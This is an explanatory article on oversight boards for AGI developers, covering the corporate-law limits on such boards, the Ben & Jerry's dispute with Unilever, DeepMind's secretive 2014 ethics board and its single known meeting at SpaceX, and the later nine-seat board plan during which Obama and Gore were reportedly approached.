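# Ethics boards and public figures as overseers of AGI developers, including the reported approaches to Barack Obama and Al Gore

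## What an oversight board is and where its power comes from

An AI oversight board is a group of people, usually including some from outside the company, who review or control what an AI developer builds and releases. Since 2013 several AI companies have created such boards or negotiated over them, and have looked to former politicians, diplomats and academics as members. The best-documented negotiation was between DeepMind, an AI laboratory in London, and its owner, Google. During those talks, the DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman said he had sounded out Barack Obama, and he also mentioned Al Gore. A former president's power on such a board would depend more on company law than on reputation.

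### AGI and the distrust of shareholders

The founders who wanted these boards were thinking of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual tasks. Whoever controlled such a system could gain great economic and political power, and a serious mistake could hurt people who had never dealt with the company. Google DeepMind's paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts "tremendous benefits" that outweigh the risks if developers take precautions. It also concedes that safety would be easy if it were the only goal, because a company could choose not to build AGI.

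Shareholders are poorly placed to judge how much benefit to give up for how much safety, because they collect the profit from a release while much of the possible harm falls on other people. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, traces the unusual structures of OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies behind ChatGPT and Claude, to their founders' doubt that the profit motive would keep such risks in check. OpenAI's founders began in 2015 with a nonprofit that they described as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", as quoted in *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025).

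Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Suleyman founded DeepMind as an ordinary company in 2010, and Hassabis still runs what is now Google DeepMind. Google bought it in 2014, and a year later Google's founders put Google under a new parent company, Alphabet. According to a LessWrong *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's history of the lab, Suleyman was the DeepMind leader most eager to press Google for an ethics and safety board. By then DeepMind had a single owner, the hardest setting for any independent board.

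### Kinds of board and the powers that matter

Most corporate "ethics councils" are advisory boards, which can give their opinion but cannot compel the company to act. A governing board consists of the directors or trustees with legal authority over an organisation's decisions, and it can normally hire and fire the chief executive. Some of its seats may go to independent members, who neither work for the company nor represent its owner. A body that elects directors has less direct control. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, for example, chooses directors and leaves them to run the company.

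Five powers matter more than what a board is called, and the first is access to information. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) points out that an external board sees only public material and whatever the company decides to share. Managers can withhold a document, send it late or bury the important page in a long file. The paper suggests that board members build relationships with a few trusted employees and check management's reports against those of internal auditors.

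A board also needs a budget to pay for outside experts and staff, and the company must not be able to cut off that money after an unwelcome decision. It needs a veto as well, meaning the power to stop a release or a training run. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) makes this power central to its definition of control, which requires that identifiable people can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and interrupt the action while that can still change the outcome. According to the paper, at most AI laboratories an outsider can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. The paper also treats a power to stop that nobody has used or tested as only a claim.

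The remaining two powers are over who sits on the board and who runs the company. If the company appoints the board's members, it can change the board's opinions by replacing members as their terms expire. If the board cannot remove executives, it depends on managers who answer to someone else to carry out its decisions.

Few AI developers describe arrangements this strong. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve developers and found oversight by a board-level risk committee at only three. Only Anthropic had a clear additional oversight body outside its board of directors. Google DeepMind's policy referred to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" but did not make clear whether they only advise or can make decisions. The scores are based on what companies wrote down, so a board with undocumented influence would score poorly.

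### Why a sole owner can usually prevail

Under Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, which governs many of the largest US companies, a board of directors manages the company's business or directs those who do. Holders of a majority of the shares can ordinarily remove any director, with or without cause. Similarly, section 168 of Britain's *Companies Act 2006* allows a company to remove a director by a simple majority of votes, even if an agreement with that director says otherwise. According to the Act's official explanatory note, the vote must take place at a meeting so that the director can speak first.

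If a parent company holds all of a subsidiary's shares, it controls every shareholder vote. If the subsidiary's directors refuse to release a product, the parent can call a meeting, replace them and have the new directors reverse the decision, however independent or famous the old directors were.

A Delaware company cannot protect its directors from removal by setting a higher voting threshold in its bylaws. In 2017, Vice Chancellor Glasscock, a judge of the state's Court of Chancery, held that a bylaw requiring two-thirds of the votes to remove directors conflicted with the statute. A staggered board, on which directors' terms end in different years, protects them more, because shareholders can then usually remove a director only for cause. But an owner who holds every vote can still replace the directors as their terms end.

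A second difficulty is fiduciary duty, the legal duty to act in the interest of another party, such as a company, its shareholders or a charity's purpose. *Directors Duties in the Age of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the duty to act in the company's best interests as limiting boards' discretion over AI. In the United Kingdom, section 172 of the same Act obliges directors to promote the success of the company for the benefit of its members, which in a wholly owned subsidiary means the parent. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that directors must also have regard to the long-term consequences of their decisions. This gives them some room for caution, but it does not oblige them to act on behalf of humanity. If the company's constitution gives it a purpose other than benefiting its members, however, section 172 requires directors to pursue that purpose instead.

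### What an owner cannot undo alone

A board can therefore bind an owner only through an arrangement that the owner cannot cancel alone. Five arrangements might work, and they differ in who can enforce them.

| Device | What holds the owner | Who could go to court |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | The other party must agree to any change | The other party, or anyone the contract allows to enforce it |
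| Special share class | Its holders elect certain directors, and the owner's votes cannot remove them without cause | The holder of the special shares |
| Charter | Very little, if the owner has all the votes needed to amend it | The shareholders, which may mean only the owner |
| Separate charity | The charity holds the controlling votes and has its own board | The charity, or the public official who supervises charities |
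| Regulator | The owner needs the regulator's or a court's consent to lift a condition | The regulator |

A contract can constrain a company only if the other party is independent of it. A parent company that signs a contract with its own subsidiary controls both parties and can cancel the agreement. Schuett and colleagues describe, without recommending it for every company, an ethics board that is a separate legal entity and has a contract with the company. They warn that even this board could not force the company to obey, and that the company would at worst be liable for breach of contract. That is slightly too pessimistic, since a contract can also provide for an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something.

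Special shares address the underlying problem by changing who controls the vote to remove directors. A Delaware charter may give one class of stock the right to elect certain directors, and under the Delaware Code only holders of that class can remove those directors without cause. British companies can achieve a similar result with weighted votes. An article on the legal-commentary site Mondaq describes a director whose shares carry three votes each and who, with a large enough holding, can block any resolution for removal. Either arrangement protects directors only if the owner lacks the votes to change the rights attached to the shares.

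The Delaware Code allows a charter to state a company's purposes and set express limits on them, and directors may cite those limits when they refuse a request. But a sole owner can amend the charter, replacing the directors first if necessary, unless the amendment requires somebody else's consent.

The state helps enforce a charity's purpose. In the United States, a state attorney general can sue to do this, and in England the Attorney General and the Charity Commission have comparable roles. Private individuals find it harder to bring such cases, though some try. The lecture slides *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* (2026) describe *Musk v. Altman*, a suit between two of OpenAI's founders, as a dispute over the future of AI argued in terms of charitable purpose, fiduciary obligation and corporate control.

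A regulator has the most power over an owner, but it enforces its own conditions, which may differ from the board's. Rosenbacke and colleagues expect AI companies to first publish who can stop what, then give an outsider a contractual power to stop them, and only then come under a regulator's enforcement. They note that banking supervision also began by agreement among the banks and became binding in statute only later.

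### The ice cream precedent

For a quarter of a century, the independent board of the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's has tested whether a contract can limit a sole owner. When the consumer-goods group Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to an eleven-seat board on which it filled two seats. The other nine directors chose their own successors, and only a majority of the nine could request the removal of one of them. The board received primary responsibility for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand, and control over its charitable giving. Unilever kept finance, operations, the appointment of the chief executive and every power that the merger documents did not list. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) reconstructs these terms from those documents.

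For two decades the board and Unilever kept their disputes private. The directors say that in 2008 they talked Unilever out of closing a factory in Vermont. In 2021 the board decided to end sales in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. Against the board's wishes, the chief executive, a Unilever appointee, added a line to the announcement promising that the ice cream would still be sold in Israel under a different arrangement. A year later Unilever transferred the local business and its Hebrew and Arabic brand rights to the Israeli licensee, which could then go on selling in Israel and the West Bank indefinitely.

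The directors sued, settled and sued again. Their contract gave the right to seek injunctions to Ben & Jerry's, and on August 21, 2026 a federal judge in New York, Kevin Castel, ruled that the independent directors could not sue on the company's behalf. He described the board's powers as "limited and outlined exhaustively" (Inklebarger, 2026, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever*), and they did not include a right to bring such a suit. The directors may still challenge new eligibility rules for board members and sue in their own names over missed payments (Stempel, 2026, *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism*). By the time of the ruling, the board's chair had lost her seat, in December 2025, and Unilever had spun the brand off into a separate ice cream company, Magnum.

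Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble", because the directors harmed the owner's investors and also brought about the opposite of what they wanted. It is well supported that the directors' plan backfired, but less certain that they harmed investors. Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value around the time of the announcement, but it had also just published disappointing results, and one of the news reports they cite attributed the fall to commodity prices. Fried discloses having served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes. The ruling on who may sue is probably the most useful part for anyone drafting the rules of an AI board, because they can fix that problem with one sentence.

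### Designing a board, and doubts about the design

Schuett and colleagues wrote the fullest guide to such drafting. They break the task into five decisions:

- **Responsibilities.** The board might advise the directors, oversee releases and publications, support risk assessments, review how the company manages risk, interpret its ethical principles or receive whistleblowers' reports.
- **Legal structure.** An external board is more independent and can hold enforceable rights. An internal one learns more, but senior managers can disband it.
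- **Membership.** This covers how people join and leave, how many there are, what they know, how much time they give and what they earn.
- **Decision-making.** The company has to settle the voting rules and whether the results bind it. A quorum that is too high, or a rule that only the company can call an urgent meeting, biases the board towards doing nothing.
- **Resources.** The board needs money, information and outside expertise.

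The paper argues that senior board members find it easier to win managers' trust and get information, which matters most on a board that can only advise. But senior people are hard to recruit, and junior people often do the actual work. A celebrity adds "glamor", which the company may use for public relations. The paper proposes that members be removable only by a special majority and for a special reason, never for the substance of a decision. It predicts that few companies will accept a strong external board, and describes even a good one as an extra layer of defence.

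Their paper appeared in April 2023, before OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, that November and took him back within days. Later research has focused on what happens after a board gets real power. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that founders guarded against the wrong people. OpenAI and Anthropic limited their shareholders' power but remained dependent on "superstakeholders" who also want profit, such as employees paid in equity and technology companies that supply money and computing power. On this account, even a board that investors cannot control can lose a dispute, because the staff can leave.

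Fried and Reiter have the opposite worry, that directors who answer to nobody may do too much. They count OpenAI in 2023 as a second case of double trouble. They expect future companies to copy what they call Anthropic's "kill switch", a provision that lets a large enough majority of stockholders end the company's trust. The two criticisms conflict, and a sample of only three companies gives little evidence for choosing between them. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) proposes turning the core AI laboratories into nonprofits under collective ownership, which would avoid the choice.

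Four questions apply to each company's board, whatever it is called. Who chose the members, and who would choose their successors? What could the members see without the company's permission? What could they stop, and could they get a court to enforce that decision? Who could dissolve the board?

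## DeepMind's first ethics and safety board, 2013 to 2015

DeepMind's founders asked for an ethics board when they were about to lose the company's independence, which they had counted on as a safeguard. Hassabis had always told employees that DeepMind would stay independent, and he believed this was the best way to keep its technology from becoming dangerous. By late 2012, independence was getting hard to afford. Venture capitalist Peter Thiel, DeepMind's first major backer, had stopped investing, according to the *Book review* of Mallaby's history. Geoffrey Hinton, a professor in Toronto, then put himself and two graduate students up for auction among the big technology companies. DeepMind bid but quickly dropped out, and Google won at $44 million. Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023), in *Ego, fear and money*, a *New York Times* history based on more than 80 interviews, describe this as the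 point at which Hassabis decided to sell.

### The terms of the sale

Google and Facebook were both pursuing DeepMind by the end of 2012. The founders set them two conditions: nobody could use DeepMind's technology for military purposes, and an independent board of technologists and ethicists had to oversee its AGI. Suleyman wanted a group of scientists, philosophers and other reputable figures to have the final say on whether and how to deploy such a system.

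Don Harrison, who negotiated for Google, objected that this structure reduced Google's control over an asset it was paying for. That was a fair description, since the founders wanted to sell the whole company but withhold from Google the decision that would matter most if the company succeeded. Google still accepted a board. The announcement of the purchase did not mention the board, and the public learned of it through a leak to the technology news site The Information. *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* (Efrati, 2014) reported it there on January 26, 2014.

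DeepMind's founders may have accepted less money partly to secure an ethics board. According to Metz and colleagues, Google offered $650 million, while Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg offered the founders a bigger personal payout but would not agree to the conditions. Jaan Tallinn, an early DeepMind investor, told The Guardian in January 2017 that Google's offer was not the best in purely financial terms, and that DeepMind chose it partly because of the promise of a "neutral ethics and safety board", though he added that he had not been privy to the negotiations.

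Mallaby's history emphasizes other reasons for choosing Google. In his account, Hassabis rejected Zuckerberg because Zuckerberg could not see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing, and he chose Google mainly because it could credibly promise enough computing power. The founders may well have had all of these reasons, along with the earlier ones. But if computing power mattered most, Google had less reason to fear that DeepMind would reject a deal over the wording of the board's powers.

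The ban on military use was the simpler of the two conditions, since it did not depend on anyone building AGI. It did not last either. In the essay *Why I left Google DeepMind*, a former researcher describes resigning after Google signed a Pentagon contract with no restriction on autonomous weapons.

### The Ethics and Safety Review Agreement

For five years, outsiders knew only that Google had promised a board. In 2019, *1843*, a magazine published by The Economist, reported that a contract backed the promise, and other outlets repeated the main points. According to 9to5Google's *DeepMind will control any artificial general intelligence it creates, not Alphabet/Google*, Google and DeepMind signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement the year before the acquisition. The agreement was meant to prevent Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property. An ethics board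 would have sole control of any AGI that DeepMind made, "whenever it may be created".

The two descriptions differ in scope. Intellectual property covers everything a laboratory invents, including the software that helped Google save energy in its data centres, while AGI is a single invention that did not yet exist. If the narrower description is right, the agreement takes effect only when AGI is created, and until then Google may use DeepMind's work as it likes. Google's conduct fits this reading. Futurism, summarising the same magazine article, noted that Google absorbed DeepMind's healthcare division in 2018 with little notice to DeepMind, and there is no report that the ethics board objected. A restriction that applied only to AGI would also have made Harrison's objection easier for Google to tolerate, because it covered nothing the company could sell in 2013.

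A trigger of this kind needs a definition and someone to apply it. Laboratories improve their systems gradually, and researchers disagree about what would count as AGI. Whoever decides that a system meets the definition therefore decides whether the board has any power. If Google decides, it can withhold that power indefinitely by calling each new system an ordinary product. The board could decide instead, but its members would need to see the systems early enough to judge them. Neither company has published the definition, the procedure or the text of the contract.

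The board's membership is just as uncertain. 9to5Google wrote that nobody outside knew who sat on it, but that all three founders were rumoured to be members. Futurism described a board controlled by Hassabis and his original team. But the founders had told bidders that they wanted an independent board, and Tallinn understood it to be neutral. A board made up of the founders would leave them, rather than Google, in control of AGI, with nobody outside DeepMind checking them. That might still be safer if they were more careful than Google.

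It is also unclear whether the agreement could be enforced. A source told the magazine that it gave DeepMind solid legal backing, but Google controlled both parties once the sale closed. The agreement would be much stronger if the founders had signed it personally or if it gave an outsider the right to sue. 9to5Google could only presume that it carried over when Google reorganised under Alphabet in 2015.

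The claims about the contract come from one magazine article, which attributes them to an unnamed person "familiar with the transaction". The reports in 9to5Google and Futurism add no other source. It is reasonably likely that a contract existed, because the 2014 leak, Tallinn's recollection and the founders' later conduct all point to some formal promise. The claim that it was legally solid has no comparable support. Two years after the story broke, The Verge wrote that the board's nature, scope and membership had always been unclear.

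### The meeting at SpaceX

The board took about nineteen months to meet. In the meantime, Hassabis told an interviewer that he was setting it up inside Google, and he played down the urgency. "We're still playing Atari games currently," he said, according to 9to5Google, adding that DeepMind was on the first rungs of the ladder. Outsiders could only guess what worried the founders so much. In February 2014, IEET's *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board*, by two professional ethicists, asked whether the board was a basic precaution or a last attempt to save humanity from extinction.

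The members met on August 14, 2015, in a conference room beside Elon Musk's office at SpaceX, according to Metz and colleagues, who cite three people familiar with the meeting. Page, then Google's chief executive, attended with Hassabis, Google's chairman Eric Schmidt, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and a few others, according to Isaacson (2023) in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, an extract from his biography of Musk.

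Musk was an awkward choice of host. He had invested $5 million in DeepMind to monitor its work. When he heard at the end of 2013 that Google meant to buy the company, he and the investor Luke Nosek tried to raise the money to stop the deal. According to Isaacson, they left a party in Los Angeles and spent an hour in a closet talking to Hassabis on Skype, and Musk warned him that AI's future "should not be controlled by Larry". The sale went through, and Musk, no longer an owner, had a seat on the board overseeing a company he had tried to keep from Larry Page.

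Musk and Page also disagreed about what the board was for. At one of Musk's birthday parties in Napa Valley, Musk had argued that intelligent machines might replace humanity unless people built in safeguards. Page asked why that would matter, since machines that surpassed humans would be the next stage of evolution, and he called Musk a "specieist", someone biased in favour of his own species. A board can work out how much risk to accept when its members want to avoid the same outcome, but Musk and Page did not agree that human extinction was the outcome to avoid.

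No account reports that the board made a decision, most likely because it had none to make. DeepMind had no AGI to release or withhold, so the board had no power yet, even on the most generous reading of the Review Agreement. Five months later, Hassabis said the board's purpose for now was to educate its members about the issues.

### Whether the meeting led to OpenAI

Isaacson presents OpenAI as a response to the board's failure. In his account, Musk concluded that the board was "basically bullsh-t" and so began hosting dinners on how to counter Google. He took his worries to President Obama in May 2015 and found that Obama understood but would not act. Musk then turned to Sam Altman, with whom he founded OpenAI.

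That order is impossible if the board met in August, since Musk could not have gone to the White House in May because of a later meeting. The emails from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which a LessWrong user collected as *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, are even stronger evidence against it. Altman wrote to Musk on May 25, 2015 that he doubted anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that he would rather somebody other than Google developed it first. On June 24 he proposed a laboratory that would create the first general AI and hold it through a foundation. Musk replied the same night, "Agree on all." The June exchange was also an exhibit at the trial, as The Verge (2026) reported when the court released it.

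| Date in 2015 | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| May | Musk meets Obama to warn him about AI | Isaacson |
| May 25 | Altman suggests to Musk a laboratory to get there before Google | *OpenAI Email Archives* |
| June 24 | Musk agrees to Altman's plan | *OpenAI Email Archives* |
| July | Page calls Musk a "specieist" at the party (Isaacson puts this in 2013) | Metz and colleagues |
| August 14 | DeepMind's board meets at SpaceX | Metz and colleagues |
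| December 11 | OpenAI announces itself | *OpenAI Email Archives* |

Musk had therefore agreed to help start a competitor seven weeks before he hosted DeepMind's board. The meeting did not give him the idea, though it may have hardened his opinion of Google.

Musk has given different explanations for OpenAI's founding. On the witness stand in April 2026 he traced it to Page's insult, as Fortune (2026) reported, and Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) called it an oft-told story. He was suing OpenAI for betraying a charitable mission, so having had a charitable motive from the start helped his case. The insult came before he agreed to join Altman only if Isaacson is right that the party took place in 2013. Metz and colleagues, who spoke to two of the guests, place it at Musk's 44th birthday in July 2015, after he had already said yes to Altman.

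Accounts also differ on when the friendship ended. Metz and colleagues write that Musk and Page stopped speaking soon after the party. Musk told Isaacson that Page broke with him over the hiring of Ilya Sutskever, a leading Google researcher. OpenAI recruited Sutskever as its chief scientist later that year with a salary of $1.9 million, according to Fortune (2023). If Musk's account is right, he and Page were still on speaking terms when they met at SpaceX, and Page had no reason to see Musk as a rival.

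Mallaby tells the story from Hassabis's side, and his account is much the angriest of the three. In the passage that the *Book review* quotes, DeepMind had invited Musk and Hoffman in good faith, and they listened to its plans and then used what they had heard to "double-cross" Hassabis. The emails partly support this charge, because they show that Musk had already agreed to build a rival laboratory. Hassabis's anger suggests that nobody had told him about this conflict of interest. But the agreement also means that Musk did not need the meeting to persuade him, and the accounts do not identify any technical secret that OpenAI took from it. The case against Hoffman is weaker, because he was not among the five people Altman proposed in June to govern the new laboratory, although he later joined OpenAI's board.

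### Secrecy, and whether the board met again

Isaacson calls the SpaceX gathering the council's "first and only meeting". Metz and colleagues call it the first and describe no other. But when *The Guardian* asked Hassabis at a press conference in January 2016 whether he would release any information about the board, he replied, "We have convened our ethics board, that's progressing very well." He said it was an internal board that discussed confidential matters, and that nothing major enough to announce had come up.

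That answer is consistent with a single meeting five months earlier, but it could also refer to a different group. Musk is unlikely to have been on an *internal* DeepMind board by January 2016, a month after OpenAI's launch. DeepMind may have continued with a smaller body under the same name, perhaps the founders' panel described in the 2019 reports. No outlet has reported the date of a second meeting, an agenda or a decision. The published evidence suggests that the board of outsiders met once, and it is unknown whether an internal one met afterwards.

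Nature World News (2016), not a strong source, noted in December 2016 that Suleyman would not name the board's members even though he had said he wanted to make them public. The next month, three years after the sale, *The Guardian* wrote that it had asked DeepMind and Google for transparency several times since 2014 and had received one on-the-record answer, the one from Hassabis. DeepMind had consistently refused to say who was on the board, what it discussed or whether it had officially met. A spokesperson now said that the company needed independent experts from outside AI who had experience of ethical questions in other sciences, and that bringing them up to speed took a lot of time. This suggests that DeepMind was still recruiting. Lucid.AI, a much smaller firm in Texas, had by then named the six members of its own ethics board.

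Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* had warned about the risks of advanced AI, defended the silence about the board. He told the newspaper that the board was meant for long-term issues, so it was more important to do it well than to do it quickly. He could not think of another small company that had been bought by a large one and had set up a mechanism to oversee what the buyer did with its inventions. His argument is a better defence of moving slowly than of hiding the names, because a board can keep DeepMind's research confidential while the public knows who its members are. Without names, nobody outside could check whether the board had any members, whether they were independent of Google, or whether they had competing interests.

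In October 2017 DeepMind launched a research group on the social effects of AI, with six outside fellows and a promise to publish everything. Quartz's *DeepMind now has two ethics groups* pointed out that there was no sign the new group would examine DeepMind's own work. Suleyman said that week that the older, secret board dealt with AGI, which he estimated was ten to thirty years away. By then he and Hassabis had spent two years negotiating with Alphabet over another board, which would have nine seats.

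### Members who could become competitors

The SpaceX meeting showed that DeepMind had picked board members for their wealth and fame, and that such people can go off and build the technology they are supposed to oversee. Musk could do this because he was rich, whereas a philosopher who lost patience with Google could have written a critical article but not funded a rival lab. In November 2015, when OpenAI's founders were planning to announce $100 million in funding, Musk told them to say $1 billion and promised to "cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide".

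On the day OpenAI launched, Altman had heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone on the new team, and he proposed raising each person's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year to keep them. The following February, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". Hassabis had hoped to gather the best researchers into a single careful project, but after 2015 he was competing with OpenAI and with Musk, who had hosted his safety board.

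The members' conflicts of interest were more of a problem than their fame. Musk's money and his dislike of Google's control were public knowledge, or at least known to Hassabis, who had taken the call from the closet. DeepMind could have asked every member to disclose plans for their own AI ventures and to resign on starting one. That rule would have applied to Musk in June 2015. It would not have resolved the conflict for Page and Schmidt, who had the largest interest in releasing DeepMind's products and were on the board because Google owned the company.

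Musk says he told Page that a countervailing force would not have been necessary "if you just hadn't been so cavalier about AI safety". This implies that he left because the board was powerless, but in 2015 he had settled on a rival before the board first met. The more general claim, that a board with a real veto might keep its critics inside, is reasonable.

OpenAI then chose its overseers in much the same way. In June 2015, Altman proposed a group of five to decide how to use the technology "for the good of the world": himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Musk became one of OpenAI's overseers but left in 2018, after its other leaders refused to merge it into his car company, Tesla. In 2023 he started another competitor, xAI.

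## The nine-seat board plan and the approaches to Obama and Gore, 2015 to 2017

Four days before DeepMind's ethics board met at SpaceX in August 2015, Larry Page announced a reorganisation that gave DeepMind's founders a new route to independence. Google would become a subsidiary of a holding company, Alphabet, which Page would run. Sundar Pichai, until then Google's head of products, would run Google. Google kept search, advertising, Android and YouTube. Largely unrelated businesses, such as the thermostat maker Nest and Calico, which studied ageing, became its sister companies.

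DeepMind stayed inside Google, but its founders wanted it to become a sister company under Alphabet. It would then have had its own accounts and board, and Pichai would have had no authority over it. It might also have taken outside investment, as Alphabet's life sciences company Verily did in January 2017, when the Singaporean state investor Temasek paid $800 million for a minority stake. Alphabet would still have owned DeepMind, but the founders could have bargained over the new company's constitution and directors.

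### Why Google made the offer

Olson (2025) writes in *Supremacy*, a history of DeepMind and OpenAI first published in English in 2024, that the proposal came from Google. More than two years after Google bought DeepMind, its executives suggested that DeepMind become an "Alphabet company" with its own profit and loss account. That puts the offer in 2016, though her dates are loose. For example, she describes Pichai as head of products when the founders were planning their board, but he had given up that job in 2015.

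Google's operational reason for moving DeepMind was the general argument for Alphabet, that unrelated businesses run better on their own. A London laboratory working on a distant scientific goal had little in common with a search engine. The financial reason was DeepMind's cost. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows' Book Launch Series*, Mallaby said DeepMind had persuaded Google to spend nearly a billion dollars a year on research in London. From early 2016, Alphabet reported its smaller companies' losses separately so that investors could see how much Google itself earned. Moving DeepMind would take its costs out of Google's figures and require its managers to show some income.

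Suleyman had already set up a unit called Applied to find uses for DeepMind's methods in health care, energy and robotics. Another team of about twenty researchers improved YouTube's recommendations and the targeting of Google's advertisements. A source familiar with the contracts told Olson that Google had promised DeepMind half the money from these improvements, and a former employee estimated that about two-thirds of the projects benefited Google. The work made DeepMind look more like a business that could stand alone. But it also made Google its most important customer, and Google might prefer to keep owning a supplier it depended on.

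### Three groups of three

The proposed board had nine seats, three each for DeepMind, Alphabet and independent members, so it became known as the 3-3-3 board. According to Olson, Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman would represent DeepMind, and Page, Pichai and Google's other founder, Sergey Brin, would represent Alphabet.

The founders were asking for less than they had in 2013, when they wanted outsiders to have the final say over AGI. On the new board, outsiders would have a third of the votes and Alphabet another third. But unlike the 2015 board, this one would have real work from the first day, because a company's directors deal with budgets, appointments and products. The directors would therefore already know the laboratory well if it ever came close to building AGI.

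Olson describes the three independents as commercial directors who would help supervise the business. In her account, the plan included a second board of six trustees with no ties to Google, who would make sure that DeepMind kept to its social and ethical mission. DeepMind would publish the trustees' names and decisions, ending the secrecy that had surrounded the first board. She writes that the founders wanted Obama to join this second board.

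In Olson's version, a former president would have been a trustee with no vote among the nine directors, rather than holding the balance between DeepMind and Google as the 3-3-3 formula suggests. Olson does not describe any power for the trustees to overrule the directors. If they had none, they could have protested publicly and resigned.

### How nine votes would divide

Olson writes that the nine directors would decide by majority. The other rules are not public, including the quorum, any casting vote for the chair and any list of decisions that needed Alphabet's consent. The following arithmetic is therefore an illustration, and it assumes that the members from each company vote together.

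| Situation | Votes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The companies disagree, and two independents back DeepMind | 5 to 4 | DeepMind wins |
| The companies disagree, and two independents back Alphabet | 5 to 4 | Alphabet wins |
| DeepMind has picked three loyal independents | 6 to 3 | DeepMind wins |
| The companies agree, and all three independents object | 6 to 3 | The companies win |
| The companies disagree, one independent is away and the other two split | 4 to 4 | No majority |

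Five votes are a majority on the nine-seat board. When DeepMind and Alphabet disagree, each starts with three votes and needs two more, so the three independents decide. One famous independent would decide the outcome less often than the formula suggests. If the other two each vote as if by coin toss, they agree half the time, and when they agree, the third vote doesn't change the result.

When Google and DeepMind agree, they can outvote the three independents even if the independents vote together. A 3-3-3 board could therefore protect DeepMind from Google, but it would give the public little protection from a system that both companies wanted to release. To stop such a release, the independents would need a veto of their own, or a rule that certain decisions require at least two of their three votes.

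The power to choose the independents matters more than any of this. Whichever company picks them effectively has a six-to-three majority, at least until one of them changes sides. Requiring both companies to approve each candidate would be fairer, but either could then leave a seat empty by rejecting every name, which could produce ties. A four-to-four tie would block a system's release if DeepMind needed the board's approval, but would allow it if the board had to vote to stop the release.

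Alphabet might also have gained DeepMind's own seats over time. Suleyman left DeepMind in 2019. Hassabis stepped down as CEO in August 2026 to become Alphabet's chief scientist, and his successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, reports to Pichai, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). These moves need not have changed the balance if the three seats had belonged to the founders personally. But if the seats had gone with the jobs, Alphabet would by now have appointed the holders of two of them, which together with its own three would give it five of the nine.

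This assumes that Alphabet could not dismiss directors who voted against it. An ordinary sole owner can, which would make the vote count irrelevant. The board would also have needed some authority over the people doing the research. DeepMind states in its filing for 2024 that other Alphabet companies directly employ its workforce, and that its management informs Alphabet's board about research collaborations and compliance and shares the same information with DeepMind's directors. Under such an arrangement, even directors Alphabet could not remove would be giving orders to another company's employees.

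### Page's term sheet and Pichai's objection

In Mallaby's account, Page gave the founders a term sheet in the summer of 2016. A term sheet lists the main points of a deal before lawyers draft the contract and is not normally binding, but this was more than the founders had received since the sale, and it came from the person whose support mattered most. Page's father had worked on early AI, and Page believed in AGI. Olson said on the podcast Keen On America that DeepMind owed much of its freedom inside Google to Page's trust in Hassabis.

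The plan depended heavily on Page, who had stepped back from daily management by that autumn, and in November Pichai objected. Olson does not mention the date or attribute the objection to Pichai, but she says Google dropped the Alphabet company plan because AI, and DeepMind with it, had become more important to its business than ever. She adds that Pichai, unlike Page, did not have the time to help one of Google's most valuable companies leave, and probably did not have much desire to.

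As head of Google, Pichai had good reason to object. In April 2016 he had told shareholders that computing was moving from a "mobile first" to an "AI first" world. A month earlier, DeepMind's program AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, by four games to one. Google then wanted another match in China, where it hoped to win back a market it had left in 2010. Olson writes that Hassabis was uneasy about the idea but reached an agreement with Pichai. The founders needed successes to show that DeepMind could stand on its own, but those successes also gave Pichai more reason to keep it.

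Mallaby's and Olson's accounts are hard to reconcile on the order of events. Mallaby puts the term sheet before Pichai's objection. Olson writes that Google first withdrew the offer of an Alphabet company, then proposed a compromise, a partial separation with a board of trustees, and then signed a term sheet. She also reports that Hassabis told colleagues with satisfaction that Pichai himself had signed it. There may have been two documents, an early one from Page and a later one with Pichai's signature. If so, Pichai objected in November to the terms of DeepMind's departure but was still willing to discuss other terms. If there was only one document, either Mallaby or Olson has the order wrong.

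In both versions, DeepMind had a written promise that Google could still abandon. Olson makes a stronger claim in her own summary, Next Big Idea Club's *AI's Journey from Good Intentions to Supremacy and Exploitation*, that DeepMind got Google to agree to a spin-out. A signed term sheet is weak evidence of such an agreement. By the start of 2017, the founders needed another way to put pressure on Google, and Suleyman put forward the names of public figures.

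### What Suleyman said at Asilomar

The two sides met again in January 2017, with one conversation at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast where AI researchers gathered early that month to discuss safety. In Mallaby's account, published in March 2026, Suleyman told Kent Walker, Google's general counsel, that he had sounded out Barack Obama about joining the board. He also mentioned Al Gore and introduced Angela Kane in person. Kane, a German diplomat, had been the United Nations' high representative for disarmament until 2015.

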